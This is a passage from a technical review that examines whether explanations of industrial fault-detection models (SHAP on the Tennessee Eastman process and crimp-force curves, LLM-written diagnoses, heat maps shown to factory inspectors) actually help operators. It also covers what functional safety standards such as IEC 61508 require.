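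The comparison with conventional diagnosis is relevant to the trade-off because it compares a black-box model with explanations to a monitor that engineers can already check by hand. However, it doesn't include an interpretable learned model. If such a model detected the faults equally well, there would have been no trade-off to overcome.

### Integrated Gradients against SHAP

Gravanis, Kyriakou and colleagues (2026) report results for individual disturbances in *Explainability for Fault Detection System in Chemical Processes*. They applied Integrated Gradients and SHAP to an LSTM network that classifies Tennessee Eastman faults. They averaged each variable's attributions over the first 100 readings after a disturbance began, then calculated how many standard deviations each average was from the mean across all variables. The table lists the variables they found most prominent, with scores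 for the two disturbances they examined in detail.

| Disturbance | Integrated Gradients | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| 6, loss of the A feed | A feed valve | A feed valve |
| 7, pressure loss in the feed that carries C | Valve on that feed | Valve on that feed |
| 11, varying inlet temperature of reactor cooling water | Cooling-water flow (5.0), reactor temperature (4.3) | Reactor temperature (5.7), cooling-water flow (4.0) |
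| 8, varying composition of the same feed as in 7 | Outlet temperature of reactor cooling water (6.4), cooling-water flow (1.6) | Compressor work (5.0), outlet temperature of separator cooling water (2.3) |

The researchers grouped the faults by the part of the plant that each should affect first, then judged these results using their own knowledge of the process. By that standard, both methods succeeded on disturbances 6, 7 and 11. This is convincing for 6 and 7, because the valve they identified is on the failing feed. For 11, it depends on what counts as the right answer. If any part of the reactor's cooling system counts, both methods found it. If only the reactor temperature counts, as in *SCCAM*, SHAP was right and Integrated Gradients ranked it second. Neither method had access to the true cause, the temperature of the incoming water.

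The explanations were worse for disturbance 8. Gravanis and colleagues consider SHAP more informative here because the variables it picked had moved further from normal, and they expect the largest deviations close to the root cause. But the fault is in the composition of a feed that enters at the stripper, and SHAP's top variables belong to the compressor and the separator. The stripper temperature ranked last of the 53 variables, at −3.2, which in this calculation means it counted against the diagnosis. Neither method gave much weight to the plant's analyses of how much A, B and C flows into the reactor. An operator with either list would have had no particular reason to suspect the composition of the feed.

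The researchers expect seven of the disturbances to affect the reactor directly. They report that the same three variables dominate the explanations for faults there: the reactor temperature, the cooling-water flow and the water's outlet temperature. These faults include warm cooling water, a sticking valve and poor heat transfer, which need three different repairs. The explanations usefully narrow the search to one part of the plant, but they don't identify which repair is needed.

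The classifier was trained on labelled examples of every disturbance, so its label already identifies the fault more specifically than the explanation does. For a sticking valve, it outputs "disturbance 14, reactor cooling water valve", and its reported accuracy on disturbances 8 and 11 is 99%. An operator would need an attribution much more for a fault missing from the training data, or for an alarm from an autoencoder, which comes with no label. In the autoencoder tests in *ABIGX*, attributions did worse than chance.

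### Graphs of cause and effect

Attributions don't show which variable affected which, so some researchers add a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. dos Santos and colleagues trained three detectors on the Tennessee Eastman data and ranked the variables by SHAP. They gave the top ten to five causal discovery algorithms, which try to infer the arrows from patterns in the data. The flow of cooling water to the condenser and the flow out of the stripper had the highest SHAP values, and both were prominent in all five graphs. The researchers take this agreement as confirmation that the cooling and stripping systems are central to how faults develop.

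The agreement is much weaker than it looks. All five algorithms received only the ten variables that SHAP had chosen, so they couldn't have identified any others. Their causal results also differed. One put the stripper outflow at the root, another put the reactor's cooling-water flow there, and in a third the stripper temperature had the strongest direct influence on faults. A plant crew would check a different piece of equipment depending on which result it followed.

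The method also can't trace any particular fault, because the ranking pools all 20 disturbances. A lost feed, a sticking valve and a change in reaction speed each have their own root cause, so a single graph covering all of them has no one root to find. The graphs also can't represent feedback loops, because they are acyclic: no chain of arrows may lead back to its start. In the plant, a rise in reactor temperature opens the cooling valve, which lowers the reactor temperature. A graph that shows the cooling-water flow as the first cause may only reflect the controller's response.

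The detector behind these explanations was also poor. dos Santos and colleagues stress that a neural network with ten variables matched the accuracy of one with all 52, at 87.2%. But about 95% of the test readings were faulty, so a detector that flagged every reading would have been about 95% accurate. The published recall and balanced accuracy (the average of recall and the share of healthy readings not flagged) imply that the 52-variable network flagged about 60% of healthy readings and the ten-variable network about 47%.

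Researchers can test causal discovery properly when they know the true connections. *A Gradient-based Causal Discovery Framework with Applications to Complex Industrial Processes* (2025) compared the graphs from several algorithms with a known causal structure for the Tennessee Eastman Process. Five came close to it, two added many false connections, and one missed many real ones. dos Santos and colleagues made no such comparison for their five graphs, and no outside expert judged the graphs. Even a correct graph would show only the routes a fault could take through the plant. To find the fault, someone would still have to work backwards from the alarm, using the order in which the readings changed.

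### Asking a language model for the cause

Working backwards to the cause of a fault takes knowledge of the plant, which a language model may be able to supply. In *FaultExplainer*, Khan, Nahar and colleagues (2024) connected a language model to a PCA monitor. When *T*² passes its limit, a contribution analysis selects the most important variables. The language model then uses them and a description of the Tennessee Eastman plant to explain the probable cause. The researchers tested GPT-4o and o1-preview on the 15 faults with known causes, both with and without a list of past causes to choose from. The explanations were often plausible and sometimes invented. They also depended on the variables PCA selected, so the language model starts from the wrong evidence if the contribution analysis misses the relevant part of the plant.

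Both models date from 2024, but newer ones still often get this wrong. In October 2026, *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools* (Kim, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, on 150 simulated Tennessee Eastman runs. Each model received a numerical summary of the run, the roles of the variables and definitions of the candidate faults, and had to choose one of six classes. The models averaged 64.67% accuracy, compared with about 17% for guessing and 83.33% for a logistic regression trained on labelled runs.

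Kim then gave the models the regression's answer along with the data. Their accuracy rose to 77.43%, still below that of the regression alone. The models more often rejected a correct answer from the regression than accepted a wrong one. Of the 295 cases where the model had been wrong and the regression right, the model still answered wrongly in 140. Of the 99 cases where the model had been right and the regression wrong, it switched to the wrong answer in only 15. If the models had always chosen correctly between their own answer and the regression's, their accuracy would have reached 92.76%.

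The comparison was unequal because the regression had labelled examples of each fault and the language models did not. For a fault that has never happened before, a 65% chance of naming the cause from a written description could be very useful. Kim also chose the regression partly because it made enough errors to study, so it was not the best possible model. Still, where labelled faults exist, the regression, a weighted sum dating from the 1950s, named them better than seven current language models did, and an engineer can inspect its weights.

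### 1,617 crimped joints

Faults are much easier to find in a crimping press, because it has one sensor and no recycled material, and each stroke ends before a controller could mask a fault's effects. Hofmann and colleagues also checked their explanations both by retraining the detector and by asking people who know the process. Their study is therefore one of the most informative tests of whether explanations find the fault, although its results conflict more than the researchers acknowledge.

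They recorded 1,617 force curves on one semi-automatic press, 845 of them from the thicker of two wires. Of the 1,617 joints, 805 were good. For another 515, they cut off strands by hand after stripping the wire (one strand in 172 joints, two in 292 and three in 51). For the other 297, they stripped the wire to the wrong length, so insulation ended up in the crimp. They trained a random forest on a random 80% of the curves and tested it on the remaining 324.

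The forest assigned 95.9% of the test joints to the correct one of three classes. It rejected 6 good joints and passed 4 faulty ones that the existing crimp-force monitor had also missed. The researchers don't report how the monitor did on the other 320 joints, so the study shows that the forest is good but not how much better it is than the monitor it would replace.

SHAP gives each joint 500 values, one for each reading, and single values are of little use. In one example, the nine most important readings had values of 0.01 to 0.02 each, while the other 491 added up to 0.66. Hofmann and colleagues therefore averaged the values within each of the four phases of the stroke and showed the averages as a coloured band around the force curve. An operator sees the predicted fault and the phase that mattered most to the prediction.

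To check the phases, they removed one, two or three of them from all the curves and trained a new forest each time. There are 14 such combinations, and they handled the missing readings in three ways (filling in zeros, filling in a random value, or leaving them out), which makes 42 models. The zeros and the random value gave identical accuracies in all 14 combinations. That is expected if the random value was a constant, because a column of identical numbers carries no information, whatever the number is. The 42 models therefore amount to about 28 separate tests.

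Finally, they showed two process experts a labelled curve for each kind of fault and asked them to rate every phase from 0 (no influence) to 3 (significant). The results for missing strands were:

| Phase (readings) | Mean SHAP value | Mean × readings | Accuracy when retrained without it | Expert ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, centring (75) | 0.00083 | 0.06 | 0.948–0.954 | 0 and 0 |
| 2, rolling in (75) | 0.00196 | 0.15 | 0.954 | 0 and 1 |
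| 3, compression (195) | 0.00168 | 0.33 | 0.861 | 3 and 3 |
| 4, springback (155) | 0.00027 | 0.04 | 0.954 | 0 and 0 |

Phase 2 matters most by mean SHAP value, as Hofmann and colleagues note. But a forest trained without phase 2 made only two more errors than the original, while one trained without phase 3 made 32 more. Both experts chose phase 3, because fewer strands offer less resistance when the press squeezes them.

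Most of this conflict comes from the averaging. SHAP values add up, so the contribution of a whole phase is the sum of its values. The third column of the table gives these sums, calculated here from the study's published means. Phase 3 has 195 readings and phase 2 has 75, so their totals are about 0.33 and 0.15, which reverses their order. The same reversal occurs for joints with one strand missing (0.23 against 0.15) and with two (0.57 against 0.27). The mean measures how much a typical single reading in the phase contributed. Removing a phase removes all its readings, so the total is the fairer figure to compare. The researchers mention the unequal lengths as a limitation of the retraining test, but not as a reason to doubt the ranking or the colours based on it.

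Adding up the values doesn't settle everything. For crimped insulation, it makes the disagreement with the experts worse:

| Phase | Mean SHAP value | Mean × readings | Expert ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, centring | 0.00040 | 0.03 | 0 and 0 |
| 2, rolling in | 0.00090 | 0.07 | 3 and 2 |
| 3, compression | 0.00271 | 0.53 | 3 and 1 |
| 4, springback | 0.00042 | 0.07 | 0 and 0 |

The experts agreed that insulation shows clearly in phase 2, where it adds to the wire's resistance, and the second expert considered this the best evidence. SHAP gives phase 2 hardly more total weight than phase 4, which both experts rated as irrelevant. In the example display for this fault, phase 3 stood out most, then phase 4, and phase 1 slightly. Hofmann and colleagues find "overall agreement" with the experts, arguing that the effect can appear in phase 2 or phase 3 depending on the insulation's thickness.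 That may be true, but the study used two experts and one curve per fault, and with so generous a reading it is hard to see what result would have counted as disagreement.

The retraining results don't settle the question either, because the accuracies pool all three classes and don't show which phase matters for which fault. A retrained forest can also find the same information elsewhere in the curve, so the original forest may well have relied on phase 2 for some joints even though it didn't need to.

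### The phase that should have been useless

The same tables also give the forest's accuracy after the researchers removed phases 2, 3 and 4. This left only the centring phase, which both experts rated 0 for both faults. The forest still classified 77% to 80% of the joints correctly, while always answering "good" would have been right for 50%.

There are three possible reasons. The centring phase may contain real signs of a fault that the experts don't know about, and the researchers suggest something like this when they say that the model can find subtle dependencies. Another possible reason is that they rescaled the forces to a fixed range before training. If they did this separately for each curve, a lower peak in phase 3 would raise every rescaled reading in phase 1, and the forest could have detected missing strands from those readings. The least welcome possibility is that the forest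 learned a shortcut. The curves come from two wires with different terminals, and from joints that people prepared by hand, class by class. If the mix of classes differed between the wires, or the press was warmer for one class than another, the first 75 readings might reflect that difference.

SHAP can't distinguish these cases, because in all of them it would attribute to the centring phase whatever share that phase contributed to the forest's prediction. The share it reported was modest. A better check would be to train the forest on joints from some production sessions and test it on joints from others, or to measure how well the centring phase alone predicts which wire is in the press.

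### The comparison that is missing

It is also unclear from the study whether SHAP was needed on this press. Hofmann and colleagues considered training on hand-made features, such as the peak force or the area under each phase, but decided against it because they feared losing information, expected the values for the two wires to overlap, and thought such features can be less transparent than the raw curve. The last reason is odd, because they then average 500 SHAP values into four phases so that operators can understand them. They could have trained a simpler model on the phases from the start, instead of training a forest on raw readings and converting its explanation into phases.

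Such a model would be easy to build. An engineer could compute the area, peak and steepest slope of each of the four phases and add the type of wire. The engineer could then fit either a decision tree with at most ten leaves or an additive model with one curve per feature to the same 1,293 training joints. An operator could read the reason for a rejection from the model, for example "compression area too small for a 16-strand wire". The retraining results are somewhat encouraging, since a forest that received only phase 3 was still right for 90% to 92% of the joints. They don't show whether a readable model could close the remaining gap of four to six points.

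The four missed joints would be the hardest part. If the strength of a slightly damaged joint depends on fine detail in the curve, a model with 13 features might miss more such joints than the forest does. A single test on 324 joints would detect only large differences, because the standard error of the forest's accuracy is about one percentage point. Repeating the split many times would help, and anyone can do this because the force curves are public.

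Nobody has tested the explanations on naturally occurring faults. The researchers used missing strands to represent both a badly set blade and a wire squashed on its reel. But they removed every strand by hand, so the force curves contain no difference between the two causes that a model could learn or an explanation could reveal.

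## Do explanations help the people who run the plant?

The two experts in the crimping study judged whether SHAP had picked out sensible phases of the stroke. Their ratings don't measure whether an operator who sees those phases would pass fewer bad joints. Operators may like an explanation, trust the detector more because of it, or make better decisions with it, and papers often don't distinguish these effects. Only better decisions would make up for what a plant gives up by installing a black box. Extra trust is useful when the detector is right but harmful when it is wrong.

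### Liking, trust and decisions

A medical experiment suggests that experts can easily come to trust an AI too much when it explains its output. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), experts marked brief arousals in sleep recordings by hand, with a black box, and with an AI that explained its markings. Their average trust was 8.4 for marking by hand, 7.3 for the black box and 8.8 for the explained AI. The researchers took this result, together with the experts' comments, as a strong sign of misplaced trust.

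*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviews 68 user studies of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced a classifier. The maps often raised people's trust without improving their work. Some studies found better performance, but no effect or even harm was also quite common. The choice of explanation method had surprisingly little influence. Automated scores of how well a map matches the model also tended to disagree with the results from people, so the deletion tests described earlier can't replace a test with operators.

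Researchers can measure useful reliance by recording a person's decision before and after the AI's advice. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026), an experiment on drone security, uses two such measures:

- Relative positive AI reliance covers the cases in which the person was wrong at first and the AI was right. It is the share in which the person switches to the AI's answer.
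- Relative positive self-reliance covers the cases in which the person was right at first and the AI was wrong. It is the share in which the person keeps the original answer.

If an explanation persuaded people to accept everything, the first measure would rise to 100% and the second would fall to zero. The explanation would still score well on a questionnaire about trust.

### Heat maps at a Siemens factory

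The best evidence that explanations help industrial workers comes from a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland. In the summer of 2021, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues asked everyone available on one shift to inspect 200 images of circuit boards, 28 of them defective (*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, 2024). The workers had 35 minutes, or about ten seconds per image, and could compare each board with a picture of a faultless one. Of the 56 who took part, six ran out of time and two approved every board. The analysis covers the other 48, who had an average of almost 14 years' experience.

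All 48 workers saw a quality score from 0 to 100. They knew that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the AI could be wrong. Twenty-six of them, chosen at random, also saw a heat map, which coloured the parts of the board that looked least like the faultless boards in the training data.

| | Score only | Score and heat map | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
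| Defects caught | 82.0% | 93.0% | 92.9% |
| Correct AI verdicts followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | |
| Wrong AI verdicts overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | |
| Time per image | 5.0 s | 4.9 s | |

The gain in balanced accuracy was 7.7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3 to 12. This is a large effect on the outcome that matters, and it comes from a randomised test in which workers did a copy of their real job. They took no longer to do it.

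The average worker made about 13 errors with the score alone and 3 with the heat map. Almost all of this improvement came from following more of the AI's 195 correct verdicts, which prevented about ten errors per worker. Workers also overruled 96.9% of the AI's wrong verdicts with the heat map, compared with 86.4% without it, but the AI was wrong on only 5 of the 200 images, so this prevented only about half an error per worker. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that explanations stop people from rejecting good advice, but much weaker evidence that they help people catch bad advice.

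The AI by itself made 5 errors. A factory that used the AI's score without inspectors would have done far better than inspectors with the score alone, and nearly as well as inspectors with heat maps. Nineteen of the 26 inspectors with heat maps beat the AI, but the average balanced accuracy of all 26 was only 0.7 points higher than the AI's, less than the 1.8 points the AI would have lost by missing one more defect.

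It is also debatable whether the heat map helped by explaining anything. Senoner and colleagues expected workers to compare the AI's reasoning with their own knowledge of the product. But when they repeated the task with untrained people recruited online, the heat map raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, almost as much as for the factory workers. This suggests that it mainly showed people where to look. A detector that drew a box around the suspected defect without an explanation might have done as well, but the experiment did not test this.

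Showing people where to look works on a circuit board because the defect is visible in the picture, so a worker can check a missing component in a second. But an operator can't check the temperature of incoming cooling water by looking at a highlighted flow reading.

### When the highlight is in the wrong place

Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld (2023), in *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*, tested what happens when an explanation points to the wrong spot. Their participants were university volunteers, who inspected pictures of chocolate moulds for a fractured bar among 81. A simulated AI first announced whether the mould was faulty. In half of the trials, a red box then marked the supposed fault. People had five seconds to decide. The second and better controlled of the two experiments had 30 participants and gave these error rates:

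| What the AI did | Share of trials | Errors without boxes | Errors with boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported a real fault and marked it | 47% | 32.7% | 1.9% |
| Reported a real fault but marked an intact bar | 10% | 29.3% | 54.1% |
| Missed a fault | 10% | 43.1% | 50.9% |
| Reported a fault in an intact mould | 10% | 9.5% | 6.7% |
| Correctly passed an intact mould | 23% | 2.8% | 2.2% |

Only the changes in the first two rows are statistically significant. Over all trials, the boxes cut the error rate from 24.3% to 12.5% and the average decision time from 3.4 to 2.2 seconds.

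When the AI correctly judged a mould faulty but put the box in the wrong place, people looked at the marked bar, saw that it was intact and often concluded that the whole mould was fine. They would have done better to believe the AI's verdict. Eye tracking supports this account. With a misplaced box, people spent 1.6 seconds searching the rest of the mould, compared with 2.6 seconds without a box, and they looked at the real fault in 54% of trials instead of 75%.

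The same kind of error could easily happen in a process plant. In the earlier example of warm cooling water, a technician who tests the highlighted valve and finds it working may dismiss a true alarm. In the chocolate experiment, 18% of the boxes on faulty moulds were in the wrong place. On the Tennessee Eastman Process, the attributions for the autoencoder in *ABIGX* found the root variables less often than chance. Technicians have longer than five seconds, which should help, but they also have far more places to search.

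The error rates in the first two rows imply that, on the faults the AI reports, boxes would do more harm than good only if over 55% of them were misplaced. This assumes that inspectors wouldn't change their habits, although they would surely notice boxes that were wrong half the time. If the explanation method misplaced its boxes mainly on one type of fault, inspectors could also miss half of those faults even while the overall error rate improved.

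### When people agree with a wrong AI

The chocolate experiment gives only weak evidence that explanations make people accept wrong verdicts. Errors rose by 7.8 points when the AI missed a fault, but that could be chance. Senoner and colleagues found a similar hint in a second experiment, in which 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Heat maps raised balanced accuracy from 79.1% to 83.8%. With them, radiologists followed more of the AI's correct verdicts (82.1% against 72.4%) but overruled fewer of its wrong ones (50.8% against 57.7%). Only five verdicts were wrong, so the drop in overruling amounts to about a third of an image per radiologist.

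The Siemens workers, by contrast, overruled more wrong verdicts when they had heat maps. One likely reason is that they could check the highlighted spot against a picture of a faultless board, and there is no such reference picture for a patient's lungs. This fits an earlier review by Fok and Weld, cited by Müller, which suggested that explanations help only as far as they let people verify the AI's answer.

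Other conditions also make over-reliance more likely. Müller and colleagues draw several of them from three decades of research on visual cues in tasks such as luggage screening and reading mammograms:

- The cue is usually right. People then stop checking, and make more errors on the rare occasions when it fails.
- The task is hard. Their own results fit this pattern, since the harder second experiment produced both a larger benefit from correct boxes and a larger cost from misplaced ones.
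- The cue looks definite. A full circle around a suspected tumour improved detection inside the circle and worsened it outside, compared with a dashed circle.

The operator's skill also matters. In one mammography study, cues helped the weaker readers but made the stronger ones worse. A plant that tests an explanation on trainees could therefore misjudge the effect on its best operators.

Whether an explanation helps also depends on how much users trust the AI, and *Adjust for Trust* (2025) uses their level of trust to decide what to show. When trust was low, an explanation supporting the AI's answer made users less likely to reject good advice. When trust was high (at least 8 out of 10), a counter-explanation giving reasons against the answer reduced over-reliance. Each type of explanation also improved final decisions in most of the settings tested. The experiments were not industrial,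 but the approach would suit a plant whose operators have stopped questioning a detector that is nearly always right. The usual attribution display instead gives reasons for an alarm to people who may already believe it.

Explanations may help less in experiments that also show people bad ones. Senoner and colleagues cite an earlier study in which explanations improved accuracy by only 1.5 points. Its participants also saw deliberately biased explanations, which may have lowered their trust in the real ones. An operator who has checked several valves because an explanation blamed them, only to find them healthy, would probably lose trust too.

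### Seconds at the machine, days in the office

An explanation has to be simple for an operator to use it in five seconds. A coloured patch on a picture works, and so might one highlighted phase of a crimp curve. A ranked list of ten Tennessee Eastman variables takes too long, because the operator would have to work out what could have moved all ten. During an alarm flood, the operator may not even have time to read the list.

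An engineer investigating the same fault the next day can compare the attribution with the maintenance log, look at earlier alarms and test a suspicion on the machine. *Do Users Exploit XAI-saliency Maps in AI-supported Decision Making?* (Haslgrübler, 2025) divides the work similarly. Developers choose between models and mostly need performance figures and the distribution of the inputs. Domain experts check whether the model fits what they know about the process. Workers act on a single output, so they need that output, its input and a saliency plot for that case.

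One of the clearest industrial successes came from experts who took their time with the explanations. In 2022, Senoner, Netland and Feuerriegel reported on a manufacturer of high-power semiconductors that was trying to lose fewer chips in production. They fitted a nonlinear model to the production data and used SHAP values to rank the manufacturing processes by their importance for quality. They then chose improvements to the most important processes and tested them in a field experiment. Yield loss fell by 21.7% compared with the average in their sample.

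The field experiment tested the improvements directly, so the gain is real even if some of the SHAP values were misleading. An operator facing an alarm can't test an explanation this way. The result doesn't show that the plant needed a black-box model, because a readable one might have led to the same improvements.

There is much less evidence about control-room operators. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues note that researchers rarely evaluate support tools for process plants during actual operations. In *Managing the unexpected* (2025), 92 people worked in a simulated control room modelled on a formaldehyde plant. Most were chemical engineering students, and their average age was 25. Each of four groups of 23 had a different level of support, from a basic alarm system to an AI that helped with decisions. Comparing the groups can show whether the whole package of support helps, but not whether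 an explanation does, because no group received the AI's advice without the rest of its display.

An older experiment did involve nuclear operators. In 1991, researchers at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway gave them DISKET, an expert system for diagnosing faults, on a full simulator of a pressurised water reactor. According to *Effects of Using a Diagnostic Rule-Based Expert System*, it improved the quality of their diagnoses. DISKET is a readable kind of aid, but the benefit may have come from having a second opinion of any kind. The operators might have gained as much from an equally accurate black box.

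In medicine, too, it is hard to separate the benefit of an AI's help from the benefit of its explanations. The review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* found that 76 of 87 studies reported positive results when people worked with an AI instead of alone. Explanations and displays of uncertainty had both good and bad effects.

### Written diagnoses

A machinist may not know what to do with a bar chart of SHAP values, so some developers now pass the numbers to a language model and ask for a written report. The tool-wear system that Chen and colleagues built is one of the most carefully tested. It works in four steps:

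1. A recurrent network classifies the wear as incipient, normal or severe.
2. The software replaces each of the ten inputs in turn with its average and records how much the network's score for the predicted class changes. It keeps the five inputs with the largest effects and computes their recent trends.
3. A random forest makes a separate prediction. If it disagrees with the network, or the network's confidence is below 85%, the software raises a review flag. Fixed rules then set the action: continue, replace the tool, or have someone check it now.
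4. The language model receives this record and writes the report. It can't change the action.

These restrictions are necessary. When Chen and colleagues gave the language model DeepSeek V4 Flash only the predicted class and the confidence, 228 of 349 readable reports contained invented attributions or trends. When they gave it the full record but a minimal prompt, only 126 of 552 reports reproduced the facts correctly. With a detailed prompt and the same record, 550 of 552 passed every check, and two other language models did about as well.

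Those checks compared the text with the record, not with the tool's actual wear. In a second data set, from milling tests at NASA, a random forest misclassified 25 of 146 cases. All 146 reports passed as factually accurate, including the 25 that gave the wrong state of wear. In one case, the tool had normal wear, but the forest predicted severe wear and all the leading inputs supported that prediction. A well-written report on that case could describe the model faithfully and still be wrong about the tool.

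Even a correct report may contain little that helps a machinist. Several of the network's inputs are the mean vibration along an axis, which Chen and colleagues say mostly reflects sensor offset and slow drift. They suspect that it also partly indicates to the network how long the tool has been cutting. In one of their examples, the two most influential inputs were such means, and the language model's report listed one as supporting the classification and the other as weakening it. The prompt forbids the model to add physical causes, which prevents invented ones but also leaves the machinist without any cause. A system that also drew on repair manuals could suggest a cause, but checking the text against the sensor record would not show whether that cause was right.

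Wrong reports could become common on new tools. The network's F1 score of 98% comes from tests on the same three tools it was trained on. When Chen and colleagues trained it on two tools and tested it on the third, the average score fell to 56%. The reports would still be just as well written, so a machinist would get no warning from the writing.

Three engineers, each with more than ten years' machining experience, rated 100 reports by the language model against reports from two fixed templates, without knowing which method had produced each one. The basic template listed the facts, and the better one grouped them, summarised the trends and matched its wording to the urgency of the action.

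| Average rating out of 5 | Basic template | Better template | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actionability | 3.12 | 3.82 | 4.03 |
| Clarity | 3.18 | 3.77 | 4.16 |
| Overall quality | 3.06 | 3.67 | 4.10 |
| Confidence in making a decision | 2.98 | 3.58 | 3.92 |

The better template achieved 59% to 77% of the language model's improvement over the basic template. It also produces a report in under a hundredth of a second, while the language model takes ten seconds. That delay is acceptable when cuts are at least 30 seconds apart, but not on a line that inspects a board every five seconds.

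All four ratings measure what the engineers thought of the reports. The engineers did not know the true state of the tools, and Chen and colleagues did not score whether the engineers would have replaced the right ones. Higher confidence helps only if the report is correct, and language models often get the cause of a fault wrong, as they did in Kim's tests.

The review flag may be more valuable than the prose. It marked 45 of the 146 cases in the NASA data, including 24 of the 25 errors. About half of the flagged cases were therefore wrong, compared with about 1% of the unflagged ones. On the main data set, it caught 9 of 10 errors. An operator can act on a flag in a second, and unlike an attribution, it identifies the cases in which trust would be misplaced. Its performance on an unfamiliar tool is less certain, because both classifiers may be wrong with high confidence at the same time.

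### How often does anyone ask the users?

There seems to be no count of how many papers on explaining industrial fault detectors test the explanations on users, but a rough comparison suggests the share is small. Müller's search for experiments on saliency maps found 52 publications across all fields, while Grad-CAM, one method for making such maps, had over 20,000 citations. Many of those citations are only passing mentions, but the gap is still large.

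Many papers argue that explanations build trust without measuring it. In *Explainable AI-Driven Quality and Condition Monitoring in Smart Manufacturing*, Ahangar, Farhat and colleagues (2026) apply several explanation methods to defective castings, metal surfaces and machine sounds. They present explainability as a way to enable trust, but say user studies of trust are "beyond the scope" of the work. *Human-in-the-Loop XAI for Predictive Maintenance* (2025), a systematic review, concludes that explainable maintenance systems must fit how maintenance staff work and think, which developers can hardly confirm without involving the staff.

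When researchers do test users, they often recruit substitutes for plant operators. The chocolate inspectors were university volunteers. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) compares a language-model chat with a graphical display for manufacturing decisions. It measures accuracy, time and mental workload, but its 134 participants were managers recruited online. In the predictive maintenance simulation in *The impacts of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) on predictive maintenance Tasks* (Cummins, 2026), participants rated their confidence and satisfaction after each repair. Such ratings are easy to collect, but they can't replace a record of whether the repair was correct.

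The Siemens experiment is the best model for further tests. Those tests should include more wrong verdicts, since five are too few to measure over-reliance, and a group of workers who use a detector that is interpretable by design. Senoner and colleagues showed that an explained black box can be better for workers than an unexplained one. Plant managers choosing between an explained black box and a short decision tree also need to know which one leads operators to the right decision more often.

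## Do safety rules ask for an explanation or for proof of performance?

At a dangerous plant, one operator's mistake or one missed fault should not be enough to cause an accident. Engineers therefore build protection in layers, and how much evidence a learned detector needs depends on its layer.

### Layers of protection

In a reactor whose contents give off heat as they react, the control system adjusts the cooling to keep the temperature steady. If the control system fails, an alarm prompts an operator to act. If the temperature keeps rising, a safety instrumented system uses its own sensors, logic and valves to shut the reactor down. If that fails too, a relief valve releases the pressure before the vessel bursts. The shutdown system must be independent of the control system, because a faulty shared thermometer could disable both.

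Engineers estimate how often an accident will happen by multiplying the rate of the initial fault by each protective layer's probability of failure. Suppose the cooling fails once in ten years. The operator then fails to stop the emergency 1 time in 10, the shutdown system fails 1 time in 100, and the relief valve fails 1 time in 100. The expected rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 accidents per year, or one in a million years. This calculation is valid only if the layers fail independently.

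A hazard analysis determines how reliable the shutdown system has to be. IEC 61508, the basic international standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs) by the chance that a safety function fails when the plant needs it:

| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Emergencies caught in a row to show it |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 29 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 299 |
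| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

The last column, a calculation that is not part of the standard, gives the number of realistic emergencies a detector would have to catch in a row to show with 95% confidence that it meets the lenient end of the range. For functions that work constantly, such as a sensor that slows a robot whenever a person is near, the standard limits dangerous failures per hour instead. SIL 3 requires fewer than one dangerous failure in 10 million hours.

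A detector that catches 99% of faults misses 10 in 1,000, and one that catches 96% misses 40. A SIL 3 function must fail in fewer than 1 in 1,000 emergencies, counting the times when the detector is right but the shutdown valve sticks.

A recall of 96% would nominally be good enough for SIL 1, but the faults in a published test are not a random sample of a plant's emergencies, and recall does not count false alarms. If a detector checks a healthy plant once a minute and is right 99% of the time, it will shut the plant down about 14 times a day. An engineer could require several alarms in a row, but this delays the shutdown in a real emergency and helps little if the detector makes the same mistake on each reading.

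Simple limits can meet these targets because engineers don't have to establish them by waiting for emergencies. They can read the rule and confirm that it is correct, which leaves the chance that the hardware has broken. Records from many identical parts give λ, the rate at which the hardware fails dangerously without anyone noticing. If technicians test the function every *T* years, it will be out of action for an average fraction of about

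λ*T* ÷ 2

of the time. With one such failure in 100 years and a test every year, that is 0.005, or 1 in 200, which is within SIL 2.

A neural network has no comparable failure rate λ because it doesn't wear out. Its errors are systematic, meaning that the same readings produce the same wrong answer every time. A second copy installed as a backup will therefore miss the same faults.

### What the functional safety standards ask for

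IEC 61508 addresses systematic errors mainly by requiring developers to specify what the software should do, then review and test it against that specification, using stricter methods at higher safety integrity levels. This is difficult for a learned detector such as an autoencoder, because its specification is partly its training data and developers can't list in advance everything it should treat as abnormal.

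The standard therefore sets a performance requirement, in the form of a failure probability, and requires evidence about the design. It doesn't require an explanation of each decision. It lists simplicity and understandability as desirable properties of a software design, so a short list of limits is much easier to get approved than a network. The 2010 edition barely mentions AI, but it advises against using it to correct faults in safety software at SIL 2 and above.

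Two standards bodies, ISO and IEC, addressed this gap in January 2024 with the technical report TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC, 2024). It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard equipment controlled by AI, and AI that helps engineers design safety functions. It sorts AI technology by whether existing safety standards can cover it fully, only with additional methods, or not at all. It also discusses properties that affect risk, including transparency, explainability and resistance to manipulated inputs. But it requires neither explanations nor a test score, because it only offers guidance, as the certification company Nemko points out in *ISO/IEC TR 5469*.

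A successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to go further. Its first part is titled "Requirements", and the other two contain guidance and examples. The third part was still a draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026. Until the requirements are final, a developer who wants to put a neural network inside a shutdown system has to negotiate with the assessor over what evidence will be enough.

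### The Machinery Regulation

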